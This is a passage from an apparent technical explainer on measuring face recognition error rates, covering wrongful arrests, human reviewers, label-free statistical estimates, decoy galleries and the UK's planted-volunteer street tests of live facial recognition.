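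When the software was wrong, its verdict cut the participants' accuracy by 44% under a two-second limit and by 31% under a ten-second limit. The difference was not significant, and the software made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether hurried reviewers accept more false matches.

### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

In the United States, a witness is often asked to identify the person an examiner has chosen. The police search for a face from a surveillance video, the examiner picks a candidate from the results, and a detective puts that person's photograph in a lineup with five others. If the witness picks it, the police seem to have three sources in agreement, but the software, the examiner and the witness may all be responding to the same resemblance.

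Robert Williams was arrested in Michigan for a theft he did not commit. Argueta and colleagues report that face recognition software searched 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and that the examiner chose the one ranked ninth. A witness then picked Williams from a lineup. Porcha Woodruff's accuser also picked her out, from an old driving licence photograph. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

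Argueta and colleagues tested how far a witness's choice can be trusted in such cases. They had 104 students study photographs of a man and then look for him in a lineup of six, shown one at a time. In some lineups, the man's place went to the most similar stranger that software could find in a gallery of police photographs:

| Gallery searched | Chose the software's lookalike | Chose one of the five others | Average for each of the five |
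|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% |

With the smaller galleries, witnesses chose the lookalike hardly more often than anyone else in the lineup. With the largest, they chose him more than twice as often as each of the others. The experiment used only eight target men, and witnesses' error rates in real cases may differ. But police galleries can be thousands of times larger, so they probably contain closer lookalikes.

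When a witness picks the suspect, the odds that he is the culprit should rise by a factor equal to the rate at which witnesses pick a guilty suspect divided by the rate at which they pick an innocent one. Witnesses picked the culprit in 55% of the lineups that included him, so the odds rise by a factor of 6.7 if the suspect came from the gallery of 500 and by 2.7 if he came from the gallery of 24,000. A detective who ignores how the suspect was found will overrate the witness's choice. A new Indiana law addresses this by banning a lineup unless the police have some evidence against the suspect besides the face recognition result.

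The known wrongful arrests do not provide an error rate. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search that used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom witnesses wrongly picked from lineups. The grandmother is not among them, so the two sources together include at least ten cases.

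These are only the errors that were discovered, as with the FBI's single known mistake in 11 million fingerprint identifications. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many searches were for people outside the gallery and how many false candidates reviewers accepted. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in five years, but nobody knows how many of those people were innocent.

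### What reviewers catch

Reviewers still remove most false matches. In the invented morgue, the software returned 60 false hits and 80 true ones at an FMR of one in 10,000, so 43% of its hits were wrong. If reviewers there did as well as Edakoth's volunteers did on the hardest pairs, accepting 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones, they would keep about 13 false hits and 54 true ones, and 19% of the hits they kept would be wrong. They would also reject about 26 true hits.

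Reviewers in the field could accept more false matches than Edakoth's volunteers did, because three-quarters of the pairs in that test were false and the volunteers may have become suspicious. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people leaned towards answering "match" when only 5% or 10% of the pairs showed different people.

A reviewer can also use information that the software ignores, such as a scar, a tattoo or a suspect's pregnancy. Such information helps most when it has nothing to do with facial resemblance.

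### Pooling independent judgements

Another way to use people is to collect their judgements separately from the software's and average the two. Suppose that each judge's rating of a pair is the truth plus some random error. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ for the better judge and σ₂ for the worse one, the average has an error variance of

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 4

If two judges' errors are independent, the average of their judgments has variance (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4. This is smaller than the better judge's variance, σ₁², as long as σ₂² is less than 3σ₁², so averaging with a judge whose errors are up to 1.7 times as large can still improve the result. If two equally good judges always make the same errors, averaging gains nothing.

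In 2018, Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues tested people and software on the same 20 difficult pairs of face images. The 184 participants included 57 forensic face examiners and 13 super-recognisers. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a judge rates a random pair showing the same person as more alike than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The median participant scored 0.815, and the best of the four algorithms scored 0.958.

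*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 researchers also found that averaging one examiner's ratings with an algorithm's could give perfect accuracy. But only eight of the 20 pairs showed different people, and making no errors on them is compatible with a false match rate as high as 31%.

In a larger test, with 84 pairs and 73 people, Phillips and colleagues found that the software scored 0.947 alone and 0.962 on average when combined with each person in turn. A quarter of the combinations scored lower than the software alone. People helped if their own score was above about 0.855, slightly higher than the 0.82 that the simple model predicts. In the 2018 test, the limit was 0.77, below the model's prediction of 0.84. Using only people above the limit in the larger test raised the average to 0.969, although the researchers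 set that limit on the same data. An agency that wanted to select reviewers this way would first have to test them on pairs with known answers.

Averaging requires ratings from both the person and the software, and many agencies want a person to make the final decision. Kokje and colleagues tested a compromise in which 86 people judged each pair on their own and saw the software's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. Their final answers were right 93.2% of the time, against 92.5% for the software alone. The method was not significantly more accurate than showing the verdict from the start, and it let through more of the software's errors (38% against 28%). Most of that 38% got through because participants had made the same mistake themselves, so they saw no disagreement and did not look again.

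## Statistical estimates made without identity labels

Human reviewers can look at only a small fraction of the pairs a system compares, but the software scores every pair. Several research groups have tried to estimate error rates from those scores without learning anyone's identity.

### Why scores alone are not enough

The hypothetical morgue compares 1,300 bodies with 500 missing people, or 650,000 pairs, and gets 140 hits. That count is consistent with a false-match rate of about 0.9 in 10,000 if 60 of the hits are false, or zero if none are.

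A plot of all 650,000 scores does not settle the matter, because it shows the mated and non-mated pairs added together. Write *f(s)* for the share of all pairs that have the score *s*, and *w(s)* for the proportion of those pairs that are mated. Then

f(s) = w(s) × f(s) + (1 − w(s)) × f(s)

is true whatever *w(s)* is. An analyst can pick any value between 0 and 1 at every score, and the two groups will still add up to the observed plot, with a different FMR each time. Statisticians call such a rate *not identifiable*, meaning that no amount of further data of the same kind would settle it.

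The scores do set an upper limit on the FMR. Each missing person has at most one body, so at least 649,500 of the pairs are non-mated. Even if all 140 matches were false, the FMR would be at most 140 / 649,500, or about one in 4,600. This limit requires no identifications, but it is weak because it is consistent with an FPIR of 10% and with any false share of hits from 0% to 100%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved more generally that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data have changed. Any method that estimates an error rate from unlabelled scores therefore depends on such an assumption, and the estimate can be wrong if the assumption is false.

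### Fitting two curves to the scores

One possible assumption concerns the shape of the scores. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, assumed that each group's scores follow a standard statistical curve, so that the whole plot is a mixture of two:

p(s) = π × p₁(s) + (1 − π) × p₀(s)

Here π is the share of pairs that are mated, and p₁ and p₀ are the curves for mated and non-mated pairs. A computer searches for the share, centres and widths that make the observed scores most probable. The FMR is then the area under p₀ above the threshold.

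Welinder and colleagues used a few labels to anchor the fit for classifiers that detect pedestrians and handwritten digits. With 20 labels, the estimated performance of one pedestrian detector was very close to the truth. On one of the digit tasks, the scores did not follow the assumed curves well, and the estimate was biased. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) extends the approach to several classifiers at once, again with a few labels.

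Perona later worked with Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues on a version for faces that needs no identity labels, described in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition* (2022). They found that the earlier curves did not fit face recognition scores, which have long, lopsided tails, so they used curves with a separate width on each side and an adjustable tail. Because non-mated pairs vastly outnumber mated ones, they also had to supply a rough estimate of π in advance, which they got with a technique from statistical genetics.

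The test used a model trained without any African faces, so its expected bias was known. On Racial Faces in the Wild, a public collection, the method correctly showed that the model did worst on African faces, and the true error rates fell within its 89% uncertainty bands. On MORPH, a collection of photographs of adults taken over the years, the method underestimated the false-match rate and overestimated the false non-match rate, and its bands missed the true values.

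On MORPH, the same family of curves fitted the scores well when the researchers supplied all the identity labels. Without the labels, the method divided the scores wrongly between same-person and different-person comparisons. The errors were of similar size for every demographic group, so the method still ranked the groups correctly. An agency could use it to find out which people a system serves worst, but underestimating the FMR is dangerous for anyone deciding how far to trust a match.

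The method has a practical advantage for a morgue, since the owner of the photographs needs to share only the scores and group labels. But in the hypothetical morgue, only about one pair in 6,500 would be mated, so the computer would have to estimate the curve for mated pairs from 100 scores mixed into a set of 650,000.

### A test built from web photographs

In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) start with inexpensive labels that are often wrong. They assume that the systems being tested are accurate enough to correct those labels collectively.

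Knott and colleagues searched by name for pictures of 80 celebrities and 2,755 athletes from the Tokyo Olympics. They downloaded pictures published within the previous 12 months, which developers were less likely to have trained on. A search for a name returns pictures of that person as well as teammates, rivals and strangers. Five commercial services (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram) scored every pair of faces found under the same name.

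For each name and service, the scores form a square table with one row and one column per photograph. Suppose that a search returns ten photographs, six of the athlete and one each of four other people, and that the service is perfect. The table has a 1 wherever two of the athlete's photographs meet, a 1 where each photograph meets itself, and 0 everywhere else. An *eigenvector* of this table is a list of ten weights that are all scaled by the same factor, the *eigenvalue*, when the list is multiplied by the table. Equal weights on the athlete's six photographs and zero on the others form an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 6, the number of photographs of the athlete. Putting all the weight on one of the other photographs also gives an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is only 1. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore shows which photographs are of the athlete.

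This grouping can still work when the service makes some mistakes. If the service gives two of the athlete's photographs a score of 0 against each other, perhaps because of goggles, the largest eigenvalue falls from 6 to 5.7 and the weights of those two photographs fall to 85% of the others'. Both photographs stay in the group because they still match the other four.

Knott and colleagues kept a name only if every service found exactly one eigenvalue above 4, which means one clear group of at least four or five faces. They then used a majority vote of the services to decide whether each photograph belonged to the group. Two photographs from the same group count as a mated pair, and two from different names' groups count as a non-mated pair. These labels are enough to calculate each service's FMR and FNMR.

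To check the result, one of the researchers spent 200 hours labelling the faces by hand. The automatic labels agreed with the hand labels for about 99.5% of celebrity faces and 97.8% of athlete faces. They also produced similar error curves for the five services, though these were slightly too favourable. Amazon's service did better in 2024 than in 2022. The newer version also did better on the 2022 pictures, so the researchers concluded that Amazon had probably updated its model without announcing it. Such a change matters to an agency whose threshold depends on the old version.

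The agreement figures are less independent than they look, because two people reviewed each case where the automatic and hand labels disagreed, and they changed about 500 of the hand labels for athletes. Without those changes, agreement would have been two or three percentage points lower. The reviewers did not check faces on which the annotator and the software agreed, so any mistakes the two shared remain in the labels.

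The method also removes difficult cases. It excluded more than two-thirds of the athlete faces, including 57% of the roughly 29,000 photographs that showed the named athlete. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that discarding hard cases makes the services look slightly better than they are. According to the hand labels, 2% of the accepted athlete faces showed someone else. The method accepted these faces because most services rated them as similar to the rest of the group, so the test counts these shared false matches as correct.

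### When the second hump disappears

Knott and colleagues say the method works only if the scores form two separate humps, one near 0 for different people and one near 1 for the same person. They rule it out for very coarse images, surgical masks, identical twins and large age differences.

Suppose that the mated and non-mated scores in a morgue both follow bell curves of the same width, and that the two groups are equally large. Their sum has two humps only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At a distance of exactly two standard deviations, a threshold halfway between the centres gives an FMR and an FNMR of 16% each. The best algorithm in the test on people drowned in the Mediterranean had an equal error rate of 13.2%, which corresponds to a distance of 2.2 standard deviations in this model, so the dip between the humps would hardly be visible.

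Mated pairs are also far rarer than non-mated pairs in a morgue. With one mated pair in 6,500, the second hump appears only if the centres are at least 5.1 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an equal error rate of about 0.5%. Face recognition has a lower error rate than that on clear portraits of living people, but nobody has shown that it does on damaged faces. Michalski and colleagues found that damage lowers a dead person's score against their own portrait and hardly affects scores against strangers, so the mated hump moves towards the other one until they merge.

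### Two systems at two sites

Medicine has a similar problem, since many diseases have no perfect test to compare a new one with. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that doctors can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by giving both to everyone in two populations. This is called a *latent-class* method because each person's class, sick or healthy, is hidden. Researchers still use it, for example in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*.

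The method makes three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests make their mistakes independently. The third assumption, called *conditional independence*, means that among healthy people, a false positive on one test does not change the chance of a false positive on the other. The same holds for missed cases among sick people.

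To apply it to faces, suppose that families at each of two centres have claimed 1,000 bodies from photographs. Two face recognition systems, A and B, compare each body with a picture of the person the family says it is. The results, invented for this example, are:

| | Both match | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 434 | 126 | 86 | 354 |
| Centre 2 | 148 | 72 | 92 | 688 |

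The four counts at each centre must add up to 1,000, so each centre provides three independent numbers, six in all. There are also six unknowns: the FMR and FNMR of each system, and the share of claims that are correct at each centre. Write *p* for that share, *H* for the proportion of correct claims that a system matches (1 − FNMR), and *F* for its FMR. The share of claims that both systems match is

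p × H_A × H_B + (1 − p) × F_A × F_B

System A matches 56% of claims at centre 1 and 22% at centre 2. System B matches 52% and 24%. If the two systems' results had nothing to do with each other, both would match 0.56 × 0.52 = 29.1% of claims at centre 1. In fact, both match 43.4%. Under the independence assumption, this excess of 14.3 points exists only because both systems tend to match correct claims, and it equals

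p₁ × (1 − p₁) × (H_A − F_A) × (H_B − F_B)

At centre 2, the excess is 9.5 points. The differences between the centres give two more equations. System A's match rate differs by 0.34, which equals (p₁ − p₂) × (H_A − F_A), and system B's differs by 0.28, which equals (p₁ − p₂) × (H_B − F_B). Dividing each centre's excess by 0.34 × 0.28 removes everything about the software:

- p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 1.5
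- p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 1.0

In the solution, 60% of claims are correct at centre 1 and 20% at centre 2. (40% and 80% also fit, but only if the systems match wrong claims more often than right ones.) H_A − F_A is then 0.34 / 0.4 = 0.85, and A's FMR is 0.56 − 0.6 × 0.85 = 5%. The same steps give an FMR of 10% for B, and FNMRs of 10% for A and 20% for B. These estimates required no exhumations or DNA tests, and they are exactly right because the example was built to satisfy all three assumptions.

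Now suppose that some strangers look so much like the missing person that both systems match them. The FMRs are still 5% and 10%, but the two systems now make many of their errors on the same pairs. If the errors were independent, both systems would be wrong on 0.5% of the false claims. The table shows what the method returns as that overlap grows:

| False claims that both systems match | Estimated FMR of A (truth 5%) | Estimated FMR of B (truth 10%) | Estimated correct claims at the two centres (truth 60% and 20%) |
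|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 60% and 20% |
| 2% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 61% and 22% |
| 4% | 0% | 5.9% | 62% and 24% |

In the last row, A has an estimated FMR of zero, so the analyst would conclude that all 220 claims it matches at centre 2 are correct, although 40 are false. Six numbers determine six unknowns exactly, so the model fits the counts perfectly and the fit does not reveal the error. A's estimate would become negative, and so reveal a problem, only if both systems matched more than 4% of the false claims.

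The other main assumption is that a system's error rates are the same at both centres. If they differ, the estimate can instead be too high. Suppose the errors are independent but A's FMR is 5% at centre 1 and 10% at centre 2, perhaps because the bodies there spent longer in the water. The method then estimates A's FMR at 11%, which is higher than the true rate at either centre.

### How often do systems share mistakes?

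Independence is plausible if the tests have little in common, and Hui and Walter gave the example of an X-ray and a blood test. But they demonstrated their method with two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated false positive rates of 0.7% and 1.6%, and false negative rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. A separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis had found similar false negative rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. It could not be used to check the false positive rates because all of its patients had the disease.

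Two face recognition systems have far more in common than an X-ray and a blood test. For each of four algorithms, Edakoth and colleagues listed the three highest-scoring non-mated pairs whose scores fell between the thresholds for FMRs of one in 100,000 and one in a million. There were almost nine million pairs, so lists from unrelated algorithms would almost never overlap, but three pairs each appeared on two lists. Two face matchers are therefore likely to share many of their errors, and the latent-class estimate of the FMR will then be too low.

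Adding systems does not necessarily help. Three systems at two sites give 14 independent numbers for eight unknowns, which is enough to test the model's fit, but all three may still confuse the same people. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people. Four were similar blood tests and the fifth was a laboratory culture, which works differently. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people and the analysis ignored this, the 95% interval for the culture's false positive rate contained the true value in only 8% of the runs.

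In that simulation, the analysis wrongly attributed errors to the culture, which was the independent test. The four blood tests all missed some infected people, so the analysis treated those people as healthy and counted the culture's correct results on them as false positives. The same could happen in a morgue with four face recognition systems and one dental examiner. When a face is too damaged for any of the four systems to identify, the analysis would count the examiner's correct identification as a false match.

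Analysts can allow for linked errors by adding a term to the model for whatever makes a case hard for several tests at once. In the simulation, this brought the interval back to containing the truth in 97% of runs. But according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, analysts need to know which tests are linked, ideally from an understanding of how they work. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand who might have had melioidosis, a bacterial infection. From the same data, they estimated one blood test's false positive rate at 3% when they assumed all the tests were independent and 12% when they assumed the blood tests shared their false positives.

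The method is therefore much more useful when the second system is not a face matcher. Dental and fingerprint matches do not depend on whether a stranger has a similar face, though all three methods may fail on a badly decomposed body.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence or agreement

Machine-learning researchers have separate methods for predicting how well a model will perform after a distribution shift, and many of these use the model's own confidence. If a system is *calibrated*, 90% of the matches to which it gives 90% confidence are correct, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that the scores must be calibrated on the current data for this to hold, and that calibration on the old test images is not enough.

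Suppose the invented morgue's software gives 95% confidence to 80 of its 140 hits and 60% to the other 60. If it is calibrated, about 112 hits are right and 28 (20%) are wrong. If the faces are damaged and the 95% hits are right only 70% of the time, about 92 are right and 48 (34%) are wrong. The staff would see the same output in both cases.

Garg and colleagues proposed a variation called average thresholded confidence. The analyst takes labelled images on which the model is, say, 92% accurate, and finds the confidence level that 92% of them exceed. If only 75% of the field images exceed the same level, the predicted field accuracy is 75%. This allows for an overconfident model, as long as it is equally overconfident in the field.

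Other methods estimate accuracy from agreement between models. The analyst runs two or more models on the unlabelled images and counts how often they give the same answer, assuming that less accurate models agree less often. As with the latent-class method, the weakness is that two models also agree when they make the same mistake, so agreement can rise while both get worse.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 collections of shifted data, most of them images. It tested only whether a method could rank models from best to worst, which is easier than predicting an error rate. It counted a method as effective if its rank correlation with the true ranking was above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one.

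| Test collection | What had changed | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| CelebA | Hair colour, tested on fair-haired men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays, tested on women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

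The methods did well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had mostly used, and badly on many natural changes. CelebA, a dataset of faces, is the closest to face recognition. Most fair-haired people in its training pictures were women, so the models learned to associate fair hair with women and were confidently wrong about fair-haired men. A face recognition system trained on few people from a Himalayan valley could similarly be confidently wrong about them.

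*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method of predicting error rates with the leading older ones. The new method uses a large outside model, trained on varied images and captions, so that the system is not judged only by its own output. Its predicted error rates were wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best older method. That is close enough to help someone decide whether a classifier is 60% or 90% accurate, but the average error is about 650 times as large as an FMR of one in 10,000.

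Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a morgue. In the hypothetical morgue, software that never reported a match would still be correct on about 99.985% of the 650,000 pairs. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this problem on MORPH, where an existing method that used 256 labels estimated overall accuracy well but poorly estimated the FNMR at a low FMR.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that methods of this kind usually assume that the mix of inputs changes while the link between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Reweighting by image quality also assumes this. In a morgue, the link may change too, because the same score may indicate a different probability that two images show the same person when they are a swollen face and a family snapshot than when they are two passport photographs.

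### Rates too small to see

Very low FMRs are the hardest to estimate without labels because they depend on the few highest non-mated scores, which lie where the mated scores begin. Fitting a curve to the rest of the scores does not determine the shape of this tail. The table compares a bell curve with a slightly heavier-tailed curve (Student's *t* with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled) that has the same average and standard deviation.

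| Distance above the average | Share of scores beyond it, bell curve | Share of scores beyond it, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.37% |
| 4.75 standard deviations | 1 in a million | 170 in a million |

The two curves are nearly the same at two standard deviations. At a threshold of 4.75, however, the bell curve predicts fewer than one false match among the morgue's 650,000 pairs, while the other curve predicts about 110. If 140 pairs score above that threshold, almost all of them are correct matches under the bell curve, but only about 30 are under the other.

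An analyst with this many scores could rule out the bell curve, because the heavier curve has about 1,500 more pairs at three standard deviations, too many for all of them to be mated pairs. But even unlimited data at three standard deviations would not guarantee the curve's shape at five. At an FMR of one in a million, the expected number of false matches at the morgue is 0.65, so there would be almost no scores in that range to fit.

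The most troublesome scores may fit neither the mated nor the non-mated curve. Suppose that 130 non-mated pairs, or 2 in 10,000, are brothers or cousins, and that a third of them score above the threshold. They add about 43 false matches and raise the FMR from one in a million to 67 in a million. A two-curve model has to assign these pairs to one group or the other, and it will probably count them as mated because they score close to the mated pairs.

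The published checks do not test this at low enough FMRs. Chouldechova and colleagues set their threshold on MORPH at an overall FMR of one in 1,000. Knott and colleagues measured how much their results depend on the choice of services, but only at FMRs of one in 100 and one in 1,000. A morgue searching 500 missing people needs an FMR far below one in 1,000.

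## Planted test cases and decoys in working systems

Methods that work without labels have to estimate which high scores come from pairs of different people. Some pairs of pictures are known to show different people even when nobody knows who they are. Two faces in the same photograph belong to different people, unless one is a reflection or a poster. Two bodies in the same morgue are also different people. Any match within such a pair is false, so staff can count these false matches at the threshold they use.

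Misses are harder to count than false matches because staff need a second picture of the same person to make a mated pair, and they can find one only if they already know who the person is. A morgue can therefore measure its FMR long before its FNMR.

Known non-mated pairs have to be of the same kind as the pairs in the search. The 1,300 bodies in the invented morgue make 844,350 pairs with each other, more than the 650,000 comparisons in the search, but the search compares bodies with family snapshots. Two swollen faces with closed eyes, photographed on the same table under the same lamp, may get a higher similarity score than either would get with a snapshot of a living stranger. The FMR measured on pairs of bodies could then be far higher than the FMR of the search. Pairs of people from one frame of street video have the same problem, because they share a camera and lighting, while a police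 search compares the frame with custody photographs.

### Decoys

A *decoy* is a gallery entry for someone who cannot be the person sought, so any match to it is false. The idea comes from protein research. To identify the proteins in a sample, a laboratory cuts them into pieces called peptides and measures each peptide's fragments in a mass spectrometer. Software then looks for the known sequence that best fits each measurement. Most of these programs return a result even when no correct one is available, as Elias and Gygi (2007) point out in *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications*. A face search without a threshold likewise returns a match even when the person sought is not in the gallery.

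One way to estimate the number of wrong matches is to add false sequences, or decoys, to the database, such as real sequences written backwards. If there are as many decoys as real sequences, and they are equally easy to match by accident, a wrong match is equally likely to be to a decoy or a real sequence. The number of decoy matches is then an estimate of the number of wrong matches among the real sequences.

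There seems to be no published case of anyone using decoys to estimate the false share of hits in a working face recognition system, so what follows is a proposal. The invented morgue would add 500 people who are known to be alive after the flood, matched with the missing for age, sex and region, and shown in the same sort of family photograph. The software searches every body against both sets. At an FMR of one in 10,000, about 60 bodies would match a decoy, beside the 140 that match a real entry. About 60 of those 140 hits are therefore probably false, or 43%. (The exact expectation is 63 decoy hits, because the 100 bodies with a real entry can match decoys too, so the method slightly overestimates.)

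If all 140 hits were correct, there would be almost no decoy hits. The label-free estimates could not separate these two cases. The decoys also provide the FMR, because all 650,000 body-decoy comparisons are non-mated. About 65 of them would produce a match, a rate of one in 10,000.

The estimate is still subject to chance. With 60 decoy hits, the number of false hits in the real gallery could plausibly be from about 40 to 80, which would put the false share between 28% and 58%. Using 5,000 decoys and dividing the number of decoy matches by ten narrows the range for the false share to between 31% and 54%. More decoys would hardly help after that, because the number of false hits in the real gallery also varies by chance. These ranges assume independent errors and should be wider if a few very swollen bodies cause most of the matches.

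### Badly matched decoys

The method depends on the decoys being as easy to confuse with the dead as the missing people are. In this table, the real gallery always has 60 false hits among 140, and the relative chances are invented:

| Decoys | Chance of a false match, compared with the real gallery | Decoy hits | Estimated false share of hits (truth 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from another continent | One-tenth | 6 | 4% |
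| People from the right region, many of the wrong sex | Half | 30 | 21% |
| Matched for age, sex and region | Equal | 60 | 43% |
| Relatives of the missing | Double | 120 | 86% |

The option in the first row is the dangerous one because a team in a hurry would probably download a public collection of faces, and most such collections are not from Nepal. A dead man's brother may match his body, so using relatives as decoys can add hits of a kind that unrelated people would not produce. Relatives are still tempting because they are alive, come from the right valley and are already in contact with the morgue.

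The choice of decoy photographs matters as much as the choice of people in them. Passport portraits would be poor decoys in a gallery of wedding pictures and cropped selfies. Errors can also be miscounted if someone used as a decoy because he was thought to be alive had died in the flood, since a correct match to his photograph would count as a false one.

Staff can test whether the decoys are similar enough to the missing people without knowing anyone's identity. If 1% of the decoy pairs, or 6,500, score above some low value, the real gallery should also have about 6,500 pairs above it, plus at most 100 mated ones. If it has 13,000, the decoys are too unlike the missing. Elias and Gygi compared their databases in a similar way and found that the distributions of potential matches were consistent. For faces, the check does not cover the highest scores, where a few close lookalikes can produce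 most of the errors.

The decoys do not need the same mix of groups as the gallery, as long as they include every group. If the gallery has 400 local men and 100 foreign women, and the decoys are 250 of each, the staff can multiply the number of matches to male decoys by 1.6 and the number to female decoys by 0.4.

Elias and Gygi search real and decoy sequences together, so the two kinds compete for each measurement. A morgue that uses a fixed threshold could search real and decoy records separately, unless its algorithm adjusts its scores based on the gallery.

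### Volunteers in the crowd

Measuring misses requires *planted probes*, which are test images with known answers mixed in with real cases in a working system. The best public example comes from live face recognition in Britain, where police cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use.

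The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, mostly film extras, with police cadets to cover the under-18s. On five days in summer 2022, they mixed with the crowds at police deployments in Oxford Street, Piccadilly Circus and Cardiff. Each wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned after every walk past the cameras, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

The police did not put the volunteers on the live watchlists, because alerts for them would have interrupted the operation. The laboratory saved the video and replayed it later through the same software. To measure misses, it used a watchlist with the volunteers on it. To measure false alerts, it took them off and left about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people. Each test had about 4,000 walks. The last column of the table scales the FPIR down to a watchlist of a more usual size:

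| Threshold | Volunteers correctly recognised | FPIR, 178,000 on watchlist | Estimated FPIR, 10,000 on watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% |

In the force's trials between 2016 and 2019, an older version of the software recognised about 72% of the planted test subjects and falsely matched one passer-by in 1,000. The watchlist held only 2,000 to 4,000 people.

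Testing on the street also exposed problems that laboratory testers might not have thought to simulate. In Cardiff, the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras failed. Staff quickly installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and recognition dropped sharply until the testers changed the software's settings to accept smaller and less frontal faces. In London, a similar change raised recognition at the 0.60 threshold from 85% to 89%, but also raised the FPIR from 0.25% to 0.30%, because some of the additional face images were poor.

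The volunteers were easier to recognise than most wanted people would be. They had agreed not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old.

The 4,000 walks are weaker evidence about false alerts than 4,000 walks by different people would be, because the same 405 volunteers made all of them. At a threshold of 0.62, one volunteer caused both false alerts. At 0.64 there were no false alerts, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.075% on the false-alert rate, which scales to about one in 13,000 for a watchlist of 18,000 people. If each volunteer counts only once, the bound for that watchlist is about one in 1,300.

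Roughly 132,000 other people walked past the cameras, but the laboratory ignored their matches because it could not tell which were correct. The custody photographs came from the Metropolitan Police, so anyone in them might have been on Oxford Street that day. The laboratory found that four of them were its own volunteers and removed them so that correct matches would not count as false.

Adding decoys to the watchlist would have made it possible to measure false matches across the whole crowd, some 132,000 people instead of 405. The decoys could have been people who were in prison on the day of the deployment. They already have custody photographs like those on the watchlist, and they could not have walked past the cameras, so any match between a passer-by and one of them would have been false.

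### The same video with other software

The National Physical Laboratory can replay its recordings through any new program without asking the volunteers back. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that a rival product recognised volunteers 89% of the time at a threshold used in some deployments. With 180,000 people on the watchlist, the product produced seven false alerts, all caused by three volunteers. This is a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.17%, equivalent to about one in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000.

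The measured false-match rate depends heavily on who the volunteers are. At a looser threshold, the FPIR was 5.0% for Black women and zero for White women, so a test with only White women would have found no false alerts. The laboratory also used the collection in 2025 to test the software behind the Police National Database, which searches still images. After that test found bias, the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

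The replayed recordings come from five days, all bright and sunny. The tests therefore cannot show how any of these programs would perform in rain or low light.

### What police count on the street

The Metropolitan Police now publish figures for every live facial recognition deployment. Their *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers 6 January to 16 October, when the threshold was always 0.64 and the watchlist usually held between 17,000 and 19,000 people. The cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces and raised about 2,900 alerts. Officers confirmed 17 of these as false, which is 0.6% of the alerts and one in 270,000 faces.

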